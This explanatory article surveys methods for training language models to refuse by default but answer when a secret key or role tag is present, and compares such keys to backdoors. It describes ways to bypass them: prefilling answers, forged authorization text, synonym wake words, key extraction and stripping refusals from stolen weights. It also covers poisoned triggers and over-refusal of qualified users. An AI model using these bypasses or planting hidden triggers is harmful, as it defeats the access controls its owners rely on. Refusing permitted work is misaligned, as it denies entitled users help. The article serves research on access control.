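# Fine-tuning AI models to relax refusals only when an authenticated credential is present

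## How a credential can change what a fine-tuned model will do

Companies that build large language models train them to refuse certain requests. An ordinarily trained model refuses these requests from everyone, whether the user is a military intelligence analyst or an anonymous member of the public. One proposed remedy is to train the model to refuse a class of requests by default but answer them when its input contains a credential, which is text signaling that the request has permission. The credential may be a secret string or a plain statement such as "authorized government analyst". A gated model is one that behaves differently depending on whether the credential is present. It is in its locked state without the credential and its unlocked state with it.

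Defense and intelligence agencies are obvious users for credential-gated models, because so much of their lawful work resembles what public models refuse. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of versions of its Claude model for U.S. national security customers, and listed as one advantage that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* reports, citing a person familiar with the product, that the models can run in top secret environments. In a March 2026 legal complaint, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, Anthropic said that Claude Gov is less prone to refuse work with classified documents, military operations or threat analysis. Anthropic describes these as separate models, open only to people who work in classified environments.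 A single credential-gated model would be another way to reduce refusals for these users.

Estimates of how much ordinary refusals obstruct military users depend heavily on who picks the questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) used 221 questions that U.S. Army veterans wrote to be realistic, common and likely to seem unsafe to a model. Of 31 public models, DeepSeek R1 answered the most, 66.7%, and GPT 5 Nano the fewest, 1.5%. The team works for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and so has an interest in the result. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) put 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics to 21 models and found very few refusals. But violent wording had been screened out beforehand, and asking a model to pick the correct statement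 of a rule is a much milder request than asking it to help with an operation. The two results are compatible because models of that period would mostly discuss the rules of war, but many would not help with military operations.

### Where the permission can live

A developer who wants a model to refuse less often for only some users must decide where in the system to put that permission. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the government, describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude. Training shapes what the model will do, separate safeguards monitor traffic in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy binds the customer by contract.

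Claude Gov differs from the commercial model in its training, monitoring and usage policy. Its training makes it refuse less often. Its monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene. Its usage policy allows analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but still forbids mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those last two prohibitions. The Pentagon still wanted them removed, and when Anthropic refused, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two different laws. A judge struck down one designation in August 2026. An appeals court upheld the other in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and its majority took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI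 models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations.

The choice of layer also determines how easily the permission can be changed later. According to the court order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had some prompts refused in 2025 because it was using the commercial model, and Anthropic and its partners then had to work out how to make the model usable for the agency's mission. FitzGerald and colleagues note that an operator can alter or remove runtime guardrails much more easily than behavior trained into the model. A gated model's permission is trained into its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so it is harder to change than a runtime guardrail.

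### How training makes a model refuse

A language model takes a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its first and longest stage of training, on a huge body of text, teaches it to continue text but not to refuse reliably. Developers later train it to refuse using examples.

In supervised fine-tuning, the examples are prompts paired with the answers the developer wants. Training adjusts the weights so that those answers become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it minimizes

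$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log f_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

where $f_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to the next token. If the answers to some prompts are refusals, the model comes to refuse those prompts and others that resemble them. The resemblance can be superficial. Johns and colleagues saw Claude 3.5 Haiku and LLaMA 3 8B refuse questions about weapons control, apparently because of terms like "engage" and "hostile intent". The wording of the examples is therefore something developers experiment with: *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), which aims to reduce false refusals, rewrites the safety examples to remove the apology and every specific mention of the requested action. Trained refusals tend to be formulaic, so much so that *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) counts them by searching the start of each output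 for stock phrases such as "I cannot".

Preference training uses two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. A common version, direct preference optimization, first measures how far training has moved the log-probability of an answer $y$ from its starting value:

$$\Delta(y) = \log f_\theta(y \mid x) - \log f_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x),$$

where $f_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. It then minimizes

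$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. To build a gate, a developer can use the same pair of answers twice with the labels swapped, so that the refusal is preferred when the credential is absent and the full reply is preferred when it is present.

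Either kind of training can update all of the weights or only a small addition to them. A low-rank adapter leaves an original weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds a trained correction $BA$, the product of two thin matrices, so the model computes with $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter requires training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Training an adapter therefore takes less computing power and memory. The adapter can also be stored in a separate file, which an operator can load for one group of users and leave out for another.

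### What reaches the model

A deployed model runs inside a serving system, the ordinary software that logs users in, builds the prompt and returns the output. The operator usually supplies a system prompt, which is a set of instructions placed before the user's text. The model receives both as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each speaker's part begins. In one template that *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* used for a model without chat training, the markers are just the words "User" and "Assistant", each followed by a colon.

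Security engineers distinguish authentication, which establishes who is asking, from authorization, which determines what that person may do. Suppose an analyst logs in with a smart card and a PIN. The serving system authenticates her by checking the card's certificate. To authorize her, it looks up her role and finds that she may query foreign intelligence. It then adds a credential to the system prompt to report that result. The model takes no part in either step. It receives the prompt, not the card, and the same tokens produce the same probabilities no matter who put them there. A credential in the prompt is therefore only as reliable as the serving system's control over who can add one.

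An operator can try to get this behavior without fine-tuning by writing the rule into the system prompt, but the model may not follow it. *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025) tested rules of this kind. In one of its examples, the system prompt tells GPT-4o to disclose the topic of a research symposium only to someone who gives the phrase "BlueMarineShores", but GPT-4o refuses even after the user gives the phrase. One transcript doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show why a developer might prefer to train the rule in with many examples. The symposium prompt also contained both the secret and the password, which a user might extract with a clever question. A fine-tuned model stores the association in its weights, so the operator need not write the rule out at all.

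### Backdoors, keys and tags

A backdoor, in machine learning, is a trained-in link between some feature of the input and a behavior that the model otherwise does not show. The feature is called the trigger. In the standard attack, someone slips examples into the training data so that a rare phrase switches on harmful output, while the model passes every test that happens not to include the phrase. A secret credential works by the same mechanism, and Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *SUDOLM*, call their own a backdoor trigger. The difference is that the model's owner put it there on purpose. (In ordinary software "backdoor" means hidden remote access. The government at first rested its risk assessment of Anthropic on access of that sort, and later backed away from it, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted.)

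A credential is either a key, which is a secret string that the model has learned to treat as permission, or a tag, which is a readable statement of role or deployment that isn't secret. Anyone who can guess who the customers are can guess a tag like "authorized government analyst", so tags provide protection only if the serving system stops ordinary users from supplying them.

A readable credential may still need to be secret, though. The default "secret prompt" in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment* (2024) is 150 randomly generated tokens, but the paper also tries two meaningful sentences in its place. (This prompt switches safe behavior on, whereas a permission would relax it.) *Identity Lock* (2025) makes "wake words" out of a name given to the model, such as SylphicMind. It fine-tunes the model on one dataset where requests include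 the wake words and the model answers, and on another where the wake words are missing and the model refuses. These wake words are easy to read and remember, but they are still a key because they protect the model only while outsiders do not know them.

A credential's meaning probably matters for a different reason. A random string meant nothing to the model before fine-tuning, so any effect it has must come from the fine-tuning examples. But the model already has associations with the words "government analyst" from its earlier training. Those associations might help it apply the tag sensibly to requests its developers did not foresee, but they might equally lead it to accept "government physician" as permission when nobody intended that.

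### One request under four conditions

According to Anthropic's complaint, its civilian usage policy does not permit analyzing lawfully collected foreign intelligence, but its government addendum does. A developer could train a gated model to observe the same boundary, with a key for a government agency's analysts. A privileged query, which the model should answer only when unlocked, might be: "Here are four translated reports about a foreign army's supply depot. Do they suggest an exercise or a routine delivery?" A public query might be: "What is the difference between signals intelligence and human intelligence?" Either query can arrive with or without the key.

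| | Key absent | Key present |
|---|---|---|
| Public query (kinds of intelligence) | A normal, helpful answer | The same answer |
| Privileged query (the depot reports) | A refusal | A full analysis of the reports |

Public queries without the key are easy to overlook, but a model that refused everything until it received the key would look very secure and be useless to the public. *Identity Lock* refuses everything by design, to keep strangers from using the model at all. Adding the key to a public query should not change the answer. If the explanation of signals intelligence becomes blunter or loses its caveats, the key has a broader effect than its owner intended.

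The model must still refuse the depot question when a user rewords it, falsely claims to be an analyst, or gives a wrong key. With the right key, the analyst should get a real assessment of the four reports. FitzGerald and colleagues count "deflections", which are replies that stay generic or change the subject, separately from refusals. Answering the analyst with a lecture on how supply depots generally work would be a failure, even though the model never declined.

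The training data needs examples of all four combinations. If the developer leaves out privileged queries without the key, the model may learn to answer privileged queries whether or not the key is present. If the key never appears with a public query, its effect on public queries is unpredictable. The table also omits requests that the model should refuse even with the key. For example, an analyst's authority to read reports about a foreign depot does not extend to putting Americans under mass surveillance. Authorization has a scope, but a single key that is either present or absent carries only one bit of information about it, so the training examples or some control outside the model must define the rest.

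### Three adversaries

An outsider with query access but no key can send the model as many prompts as the serving system allows. He can reword the depot question, claim a rank, guess at keys, or try to get the model to output the key. He achieves a bypass if he gets the unlocked behavior without the credential.

An insider or thief who has the key doesn't need to trick the model, because it will answer the depot question as its developer designed it to. The damage depends on how much one key unlocks, whether anyone notices its misuse, and whether the owner can cancel it. An administrator can close a user's account in a minute, but a key trained into the weights keeps working until someone retrains the model or sets the serving system to block that string.

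The third adversary has the weights, so he can bypass the serving system, run the model on his own machines and change it as he likes. FitzGerald and colleagues altered the weights of their own company's military model and raised the share of the veterans' questions it answered from 3% to 69.5%, while its performance on other military tasks fell by an average of 2%. That model had no key, but someone who steals the weights of a gated model could likewise try to remove the refusals directly, without learning the string that was supposed to lift them.

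## The case for teaching one model to obey a key

Proponents of credential-gated models argue that ordinary refusals fail qualified users. Liu and colleagues give the example of a question about prescription drugs. Developers have reasons to make a model refuse it, including misuse and legal liability, but a licensed healthcare provider may need the answer for research and has the expertise to handle it. The information is in the model's weights, but what Liu and colleagues call "one-size-fits-all" alignment withholds it from everyone.

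Teaching one model to obey a key spares a developer from maintaining separate models for qualified users. Liu and colleagues argue that each separate version would have to be aligned with both general safety principles and its user group's own rules, so the work grows with the number of groups. Saha, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025), in *sudoLLM*, add that separate models need separate datasets and storage. El Feghali, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks*, add the overhead of serving several variants at once. The argument probably matters less to a large company than to a small one. Anthropic already maintains separate models for its national security customers, and Saha and colleagues concede that adapters can reduce some of the burden.

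Another remedy is to leave the model unrestricted and filter its answers. Liu and colleagues imagine a module that picks from several candidate answers one that the user may see. The model generates the candidates without information about the user's permissions, so each may mix public and privileged material. If a member of the public asks how armies keep their depots stocked and every candidate cites a restricted report, the filter must reject them all, even though public facts would have been enough. Saha and colleagues also argue that filters tend to be weaker than the models they guard, and so misjudge unusual or creatively phrased requests. Liu and colleagues' objection doesn't apply in the same way to a filter that checks the question before the model answers it.

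Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Backdoor4Good* that a trigger can be a "controllable and auditable" interface to a model's behavior. They group SudoLM and IdentityLock with triggers that strengthen refusals, change the writing style or prove who owns a model. They fine-tuned four models with 200 triggered and 200 ordinary examples per task, which took only two to four minutes. In the access-control task, a trigger in the system prompt was meant to switch the model from a disclaimer to a privileged medical answer. It did so on every triggered test prompt for three of the models and on 82% for Gemma 2 9B, and no model gave the privileged answer without it. The tests used ordinary prompts, and nobody tried to get around the trigger. *Backdoor4Good* leaves to future work the tools an auditor would need to find out which triggers a model contains.

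### How SudoLM learns its key

In SudoLM (Liu et al., ACL 2025), a model's owner designates some of the knowledge in its weights as privileged and leaves the rest public. The model should refuse only when a user requests privileged knowledge without the key. This division affects only the model's behavior, since the weights still contain all of the knowledge when the model is locked.

To make a key, Liu and colleagues pick 10 random tokens from the model's vocabulary. They wanted a string that would not change the meaning of a query and that outsiders could not easily guess. The sample key for Llama 3 is a jumble of word fragments in several languages and alphabets. The key goes in the system prompt. In one example, the team instead put it in the user's message, before a question about rough teeth after whitening. Even after fine-tuning, the model treated the key as garbled multilingual text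 and offered to help decipher it.

The training data pairs each query with a preferred and a rejected answer, and for privileged queries the key determines which is which.

| Training example | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Term in the printed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privileged query with the key | Detailed | Refusal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}}$ |
| Privileged query without the key | Refusal | Detailed | None |
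| Public query without the key | Detailed | Refusal | $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$ |

The loss is direct preference optimization with the key, $\lambda$, added to the input. As before, $\Delta$ is the change in an answer's log-probability since the start of this training, here given the key and the query, $\Delta(y \mid \lambda, x)$, or the query alone, $\Delta(y \mid x)$. The two printed terms are

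$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w \mid \lambda, x) - \Delta(y_l \mid \lambda, x)]\big), \quad x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{priv}},$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w \mid x) - \Delta(y_l \mid x)]\big), \quad x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{pub}},$$

and the total is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SUDO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{priv}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{pub}}$. Again $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, while $\mathcal{D}_{\text{priv}}$ and $\mathcal{D}_{\text{pub}}$ are the sets of privileged and public training queries. Before training, every $\Delta$ is zero, so each term equals $-\log \sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.69, and training pushes it toward zero.

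Both printed terms reward a detailed answer over a refusal. No term covers privileged queries without the key, which are the only ones where the model should learn to refuse. Taken literally, the equations would train a model to answer everything. The data description does require those refusals, and they need a third term. With $r$ for the refusal and $a$ for the detailed answer, it would be

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{lock}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(r \mid x) - \Delta(a \mid x)]\big), \quad x \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{priv}}.$$

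The finished models do refuse, so the team almost certainly trained on such examples and only omitted them from the notation. But a developer who followed the equations alone would not get a gate. The data description also doesn't mention public queries with the key, though the team tests them.

### Results on medical questions and invented authors

Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Llama 3 8B, all open models from Meta. In one experiment the privileged knowledge was the whole field of medicine. The data came from about 7,320 exchanges between patients and doctors on an online forum, and the team held back a fifth of them for testing. For public test queries, they had GPT-4 write 1,000 questions unrelated to medicine.

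The other experiment used a much finer distinction between privileged and public questions. Its dataset, TOFU, has 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions about each. The team first trained the models to memorize all 200 profiles, then made 20 of the authors privileged, so privileged and public questions differed only in which author they were about.

The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2PR/(P+R)$. Precision is the share of the model's detailed answers that it should have given, and recall is the share of answerable queries it answered. The table also shows the rate at which each model answered privileged queries without the key, which can be calculated from the published precision and recall.

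| Model | Medical F1 | Medical queries answered without the key | Author F1 | Author queries answered without the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75.00 | 100% | 95.24 | 100% |
| Refuses every privileged query | 50.00 | 0% | 94.74 | 0% |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 7B | 99.75 | 0.8% | 97.84 | 17% |
| SudoLM, Llama 2 13B | 100 | 0% | 98.97 | 1% |
| SudoLM, Llama 3 8B | 99.83 | 0.5% | 97.06 | 11% |

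The author scores are less impressive than they look, because a model with no gate at all gets 95.24 (top row). It scores this high because the author test has 4,000 cases that call for an answer (3,600 public questions, and 400 privileged ones with the key) and only 400 that call for a refusal. Llama 3's recall of 95.30% means that it answered 3,812 of the 4,000 and wrongly refused the other 188. Its precision of 98.88% means that it also answered about 43 of the 400 questions it should have refused, or 11%.

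The gate worked almost perfectly for a broad topic and noticeably less well for a narrow set of facts. The medical test was also easy in one respect, because its public questions had nothing to do with medicine, so it doesn't show how the model would treat a question about vitamins or the biology of sleep. A rule that allows access to files on one foreign army but not another would probably resemble the author test more than the medical one.

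The model's general ability was about the same whether it was locked or unlocked. The team tested this with MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers out of 10, and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. After the medical training, Llama 3's MT-Bench score fell from 8.13 to 7.97 with the key and 7.91 without it. Its MMLU score fell from 65.2 to 63.9 in both states, and its ARC-Challenge score fell from 83.1 to 82.3 with the key and 82.1 without it. Losses were larger in the author experiment, where the MT-Bench score fell to about 7.5. But a model trained to memorize the profiles without a gate scored 7.52, so memorization explains most of that loss.

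Key holders also got answers as good as those of a model without a gate. GPT-4 compared the medical answers with the doctors' replies and gave unlocked Llama 3 a score of 92.5. The same model fine-tuned on the medical data without a gate scored 91.8, and the original model scored 81.2. This is good evidence that a gate doesn't have to make the unlocked model's answers worse.

How well these results hold up elsewhere is less certain. None of the wrong keys that the team tried unlocked the models, but when Li and Kim (2026), in *Position*, repeated the main tests, they found substantially lower performance. Liu and colleagues themselves admit that the key is fixed, which makes it hard to use where credentials change often. They also admit that one key allows only two levels of access, and suggest several keys as future work. (They list reliance on a single base model as a further limitation,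 although they report results for three.)

### Wake words for a private model

*Identity Lock* is designed for a small company that fine-tunes a model through another firm's service and then has its API key leaked. The company controls only the training data, so the model has to learn from that data alone to answer only when a question begins with wake words, such as "Hey! SylphicMind!" The wake words go in front of 90% of the training questions. The other 10% have no wake words, and their answer is always "Sorry, I don't know."

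The uneven split makes sense because the model needs many examples to learn agriculture or law, but few to learn one stock refusal. When the team varied the share of refusals for a Llama model on one set of exam questions, the unlocked model did best at around 10%. With more refusals, the model had fewer real answers to learn from, and its accuracy dropped.

The team tested six open models on exam questions and dialogues, and reported a "pass rate" with and without the wake words. They define a pass as a correct answer, but an ordinary fine-tuned model with 64% accuracy gets a pass rate of 100%, so the measure evidently counts any answer that isn't a refusal. Without the wake words, pass rates were mostly below 5%, and the highest average for any dataset was 14%. With them, most were at or near 100%. Unlocked accuracy usually stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning, and for Qwen2 7B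 it rose from 75.6% to 78.0% on the larger exam dataset. But on one part of that dataset, Mistral 7B still refused 16% of questions with the wake words, and its accuracy fell from 51% to 36%.

The method also worked through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, though unevenly. Without the wake words, GPT-4o mini answered 1% of exam questions but 19% of medical dialogue questions. An organization that wants to keep outsiders from using its medical assistant could hardly accept a 19% rate.

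IdentityLock adds a key that people can remember, but words with similar meanings can also unlock the model. When the wake word was "Vivid", the team could unlock almost every answer with "Bright", "Lively" or "Vibrant". The invented name "SylphicMind" did better, but not perfectly. "AiryIntellect" failed to unlock that model, but "EtherealMind" unlocked 99.8% of answers. SudoLM's random tokens have no synonyms, which is a good reason to prefer them when software rather than a person supplies the key.

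### A signal that the user never handles

In Saha and colleagues' sudoLLM, a different system from the similarly named SudoLM, users log in as usual and have no key to type, lose or share. A small language model then rewrites every query before the main model receives it, slightly favoring some words for trusted experts and other words for laypeople. The main model learns to answer sensitive questions that have the experts' word pattern and refuse those that have the laypeople's.

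To set up the signal, the team takes the small model's tokens and reserves for both users those that make up the 500 most common words. It then splits the tokens of rarer words at random into two halves, one for Alice and one for Bob. As the small model writes, it assigns each possible next token $w$ a score $l(w)$. The system adjusts that score for user $u$ as follows:

$$l_u(w) = \begin{cases} l(w) & \text{if } w \in V_u, \\ l(w) - k & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

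$V_u$ is the set of tokens that the user's version may freely use, and $k$ is a penalty, which the team set to 10. Probabilities are proportional to the exponential of the scores, so the penalty divides a token's odds relative to any unpenalized token by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. The resulting text still looks natural. For example, in a question about what is "required" for two kinds of magnetism, Alice's version uses "essential" and Bob's uses "necessary".

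The team fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-mini on 6,000 questions, split equally among medicine, law and general trivia, with one version for each user. Medicine and law stood in for dangerous subjects because the models' terms of service forbade training on dangerous ones. For comparison, the team fine-tuned the same models on the questions in their original wording and tried instructions without fine-tuning.

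Both kinds of fine-tuning worked on new questions from the medical and legal datasets used in training, but their results differed on other datasets. GPT-4o should have refused all of Bob's questions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It refused 70% with instructions alone, 1% after ordinary fine-tuning and 100% after fine-tuning with the signal. Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have taught the model to refuse questions that resembled its training examples, rather than medical questions in general. The signal also helped the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, but that model still answered 36% of Bob's MedQA questions.

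Saha and colleagues describe the result as a model that "fails closed", meaning it refuses when in doubt. Bob could still ask about harmless subjects, and GPT-4o answered 97% of his mathematics questions. But the same caution led GPT-4o to refuse 15% of Alice's questions on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model refused none. This is a serious drawback in a system meant to stop refusing qualified people.

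The signal also made one attack much less effective. The team took the first words of a real answer, presented them as something the model had already begun to write, and asked it to continue. With 25 words, the attack got an answer for Bob in 15% of attempts on the ordinarily fine-tuned GPT-4o and 0.4% on the version with the signal. With Alice's wording, the same attack succeeded in 93% of attempts, which is strong evidence that the model was responding to the signal. GPT-4.1-mini remained far easier to attack, with success rates between 23% and 44%.

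Rewriting has drawbacks too. The system runs a second model on every query (Qwen 2.5 7B in the main tests), which offsets some of the savings from not maintaining two main models. It also changes the user's wording. This made little difference in a check on exam questions, where OpenAI's o1 model scored 89.2% on the originals and between 88% and 89% on the rewritten versions. It could matter more for the analyst's four translated reports, because their exact wording may be part of the evidence and the rewriter could swap one rare word for another.

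### More than two levels of access

An agency usually has more than two kinds of user, and several later designs allow for this. Khan (2025), in *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)*, trained small models with three roles, each with its own key, and tested every key against every role. His system also scrambles the model's internal state just before the model produces output, and unscrambles it only for the right key. El Feghali and colleagues take the key out of the prompt. Their key is a list of weights to rearrange, which turns the public version of a model into a more capable one, and they show that one model can hold several such levels. The method requires pretraining a model from scratch, and the largest they built has 650 million weights.

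Adding triggers to a model can cause interference. When Li, Zhao and colleagues installed all four triggers at once, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B kept responding to each of them, but in Gemma 2 9B the access-control trigger became much less reliable while the other three still worked. This suggests that each new key needs testing alongside the old ones, although the four triggers had different functions and did not represent four clearance levels.

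Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, replace the single key with readable permission labels and train the model to compare them in writing before it answers. The serving system puts the user's labels, $C_u$, in the system prompt. The question, any documents supplied with it and any software tools the model might call also have labels, $C_q$, $C_e$ and $C_g$. The model should answer only if

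$$C_q \cup C_e \cup C_g \subseteq C_u,$$

that is, if the user holds every label that the task requires. These labels are tags, so the serving system must keep users from writing their own.

Suppose the depot question requires the label "foreign intelligence" and the analyst holds only "cybersecurity". The model first writes that the problem is about foreign intelligence, then that the user's permission is cybersecurity, then that the two do not match. Only after that does it write its reply, which is a refusal. If $X$ is the whole input, $T$ the written comparison and $Y$ the reply, the probability of the output is

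$$\pi_\theta(Y, T \mid X) = \pi_\theta(T \mid X)\,\pi_\theta(Y \mid X, T),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model with weights $\theta$. The second factor is the point of the design, since the reply depends on the comparison that the model has just written. Training is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on $T$ followed by $Y$. The examples cover users with the right labels, users with the wrong ones, and members of the public with none. A model that has seen only the first and last groups might learn to accept any label at all.

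The team tested the method on Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, using datasets with 3 to 1,234 labels each. The models refused nearly all unauthorized requests. On WMDP, a set of questions about biological, chemical and cyber hazards, users with the wrong label got an answer at most 0.3% of the time, even when they tried to talk the model out of refusing. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, was the weakest, answering 6.5% of questions from users with no label and 9% under one of the attacks. The team counted any reply containing "Sorry" as a refusal.

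By the same measure, SudoLM answered between 79% and 100% of plain questions from users with the wrong label, but the version tested may have been undertrained. Li, Liu and colleagues rebuilt SudoLM with readable labels in place of its secret random key, and trained it at a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) of 0.000005. When they trained Llama with their own method at 0.00001, twice that rate, it failed to learn the difference between authorized and unauthorized users. However, the two methods use different losses and may need different rates.

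A further experiment tested whether the written comparison controls the reply. The team took requests that Qwen3 would normally answer and inserted a false statement into the process, for example that the permissions did not match. The refusal rate rose from 0% to 100%, whichever step they falsified, so the comparison does affect the reply. A forged statement of approval would therefore probably get the model to answer requests it should refuse, so the serving system must prevent users from writing the beginning of the model's reply.

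Li, Liu and colleagues also compared their method with the two remedies that Liu and colleagues had rejected. One was an outside classifier that decides which permission a question needs before the main model can answer, and the other was a separate sub-model for each permission. The table gives the percentage of questions that each system answered correctly for users with the right label, in the order Qwen, Llama, Mistral.

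| Method | WMDP, 3 labels | MMLU, 57 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning with no access control | 61.8 / 68.2 / 67.5 | 59.5 / 69.5 / 67.3 |
| Outside classifier | 61.2 / 67.5 / 65.0 | 46.3 / 55.5 / 53.6 |
| Separate sub-models | 51.8 / 65.2 / 60.4 | 56.0 / 67.0 / 55.0 |
| Chain-of-Authorization | 59.6 / 67.8 / 69.0 | 56.4 / 62.9 / 57.0 |

With 57 subjects, the outside classifier lowered accuracy for authorized users by 13 or 14 percentage points, presumably because it mistook one subject for another and blocked people who had the right label. This supports the proponents' claim that outside controls refuse too much. With only three labels, the loss was under 3 points, and for Qwen it was smaller than the loss from Chain-of-Authorization. The classifier was RoBERTa-base, a small and old model, and a stronger one would probably make fewer mistakes. Separate sub-models did worse than the single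 model in four of the six comparisons, about as well in one, and clearly better in one (Llama on the 57 subjects). An agency with a few broad permissions would therefore gain little accuracy from training them into one model, though a gain is more plausible for an agency with dozens of narrow permissions.

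## The case for treating such keys as backdoors

The designers of gated models mostly accept that a permission key is a kind of backdoor. Liu and colleagues call SudoLM's key a backdoor trigger and its training "backdoored alignment". Li, Zhao and colleagues argue that "intent and governance" determine whether a backdoor is a threat or a safety feature.

In a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Li and Kim argue that researchers should stop using the label "positive backdoor" because people can easily misread it as a claim that a trigger is safe because its owner means well. A trigger protects something only if it is hard to get around, survives later training and can be verified, and good intentions guarantee none of these. Li and Kim propose the neutral name "Secret Alignment" for any hidden link between a trigger and a behavior. They also propose presuming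 that any protection built on such a link is insecure until it passes strict, standardized tests. They do not want to ban triggers, and they think some uses are reasonable.

### The same mechanism

Li and Kim describe a backdoor with two mappings. A query $q$ gets the answer $r_1$, and the same query with a secret string $s$ in front of it gets a different answer, $r_2$:

$$q \to r_1, \qquad s + q \to r_2.$$

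For the question about the foreign depot, $r_1$ is a refusal and $r_2$ is a full analysis. If an attacker poisons a coding assistant, $q$ might be a request for a login page, with sound code as $r_1$ and code with a hidden flaw as $r_2$.

The training can be the same too. With supervised fine-tuning, whoever installs the trigger minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{(q,\,r_1)} \log f_\theta(r_1 \mid q) \;-\; \sum_{(q,\,r_2)} \log f_\theta(r_2 \mid s + q).$$

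The first sum trains the model's behavior without the trigger, and the second trains its behavior with it. IdentityLock and Backdoor4Good both use an objective of this form, although Backdoor4Good adds a weight to the second sum. An attacker could use the same objective with different answers in the data, and nothing in the formula represents who chose $s$ or why.

The trigger in *Identity Lock* controls the model's answer in the same way as the trigger in a backdoor attack. *Identity Lock* claims "a crucial difference" from an attack because its model answers correctly with the trigger and uselessly without it, whereas a poisoned model behaves well until the trigger appears. But the two differ only in which answers serve as $r_1$ and $r_2$.

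### Which differences are in the weights

A permission key can still differ from an attacker's backdoor in its owner's intent, whether the owner discloses it, who holds the trigger, and what the trigger unlocks.

The weights don't record intent, because the same training run on the same examples would produce the same weights whether an agency or a thief wrote the examples. A backdoor-like link also doesn't prove that anyone intended it, since *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models that picked up such links incidentally from their training data. The paper also cites work by Lasnier and colleagues on triggers that switch a model's output language. Those triggers acted largely through attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that the model already used for output language. If permission keys work similarly, an inspector would have no separate module to examine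 for signs of malice.

Disclosure is also a fact about the institution, but some definitions of a backdoor depend on it. The glossary of NIST, the U.S. standards agency, defines a backdoor as an "undocumented way of gaining access" to a computer system, so a documented key would not qualify. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary* reproduces another official definition, "an intentionally designed vulnerability that enables access", which could include a key that everyone knows about. Machine learning researchers often treat malice as part of the term's meaning. *Backdoor Learning* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who chooses the trigger and maliciously changes the model's predictions.

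An owner can also disclose a key only in part, by announcing that it exists and what it unlocks but keeping the string secret, as with a password. Li, Zhao and colleagues describe beneficial triggers as typically transparent, yet the triggers in their own design are invisible to end users. Partial disclosure would make the two compatible.

The weights don't record who holds the trigger either. To prevent leaks, Liu and colleagues call for secure key management, which is the institution's responsibility.

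The behavior the trigger unlocks, however, is in the weights, so anyone who finds the string can enter it and see what changes. This can reveal a difference from many attacks, because an analyst with a key gets the help she asked for, while a poisoned coding assistant harms the person using it. But the same analysis of the depot reports could be legitimate for her and a serious breach for someone else, depending on the institution's rules, which are not in the weights.

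Li, Zhao and colleagues are right that intent and governance separate a feature from a threat, but this helps their case less than it might seem to. Intent can make a key legitimate without making it work. Governance can protect the key, but the protection is only as good as the institution that provides it.

### Triggers that prove ownership or restore refusals

Li and Kim compare SudoLM with two other protective uses of triggers. One helps a company prove that it made a model. A company that releases a model's weights may forbid commercial use, but someone can fine-tune the model and pass it off as their own. Comparing the weights doesn't settle who made it, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed in *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*. They measured how far various models' weights were from those of Llama 2 7B. The distances ranged from 0.7 to 189 for eleven models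 derived from it, and from 115 to 145 for three unrelated models.

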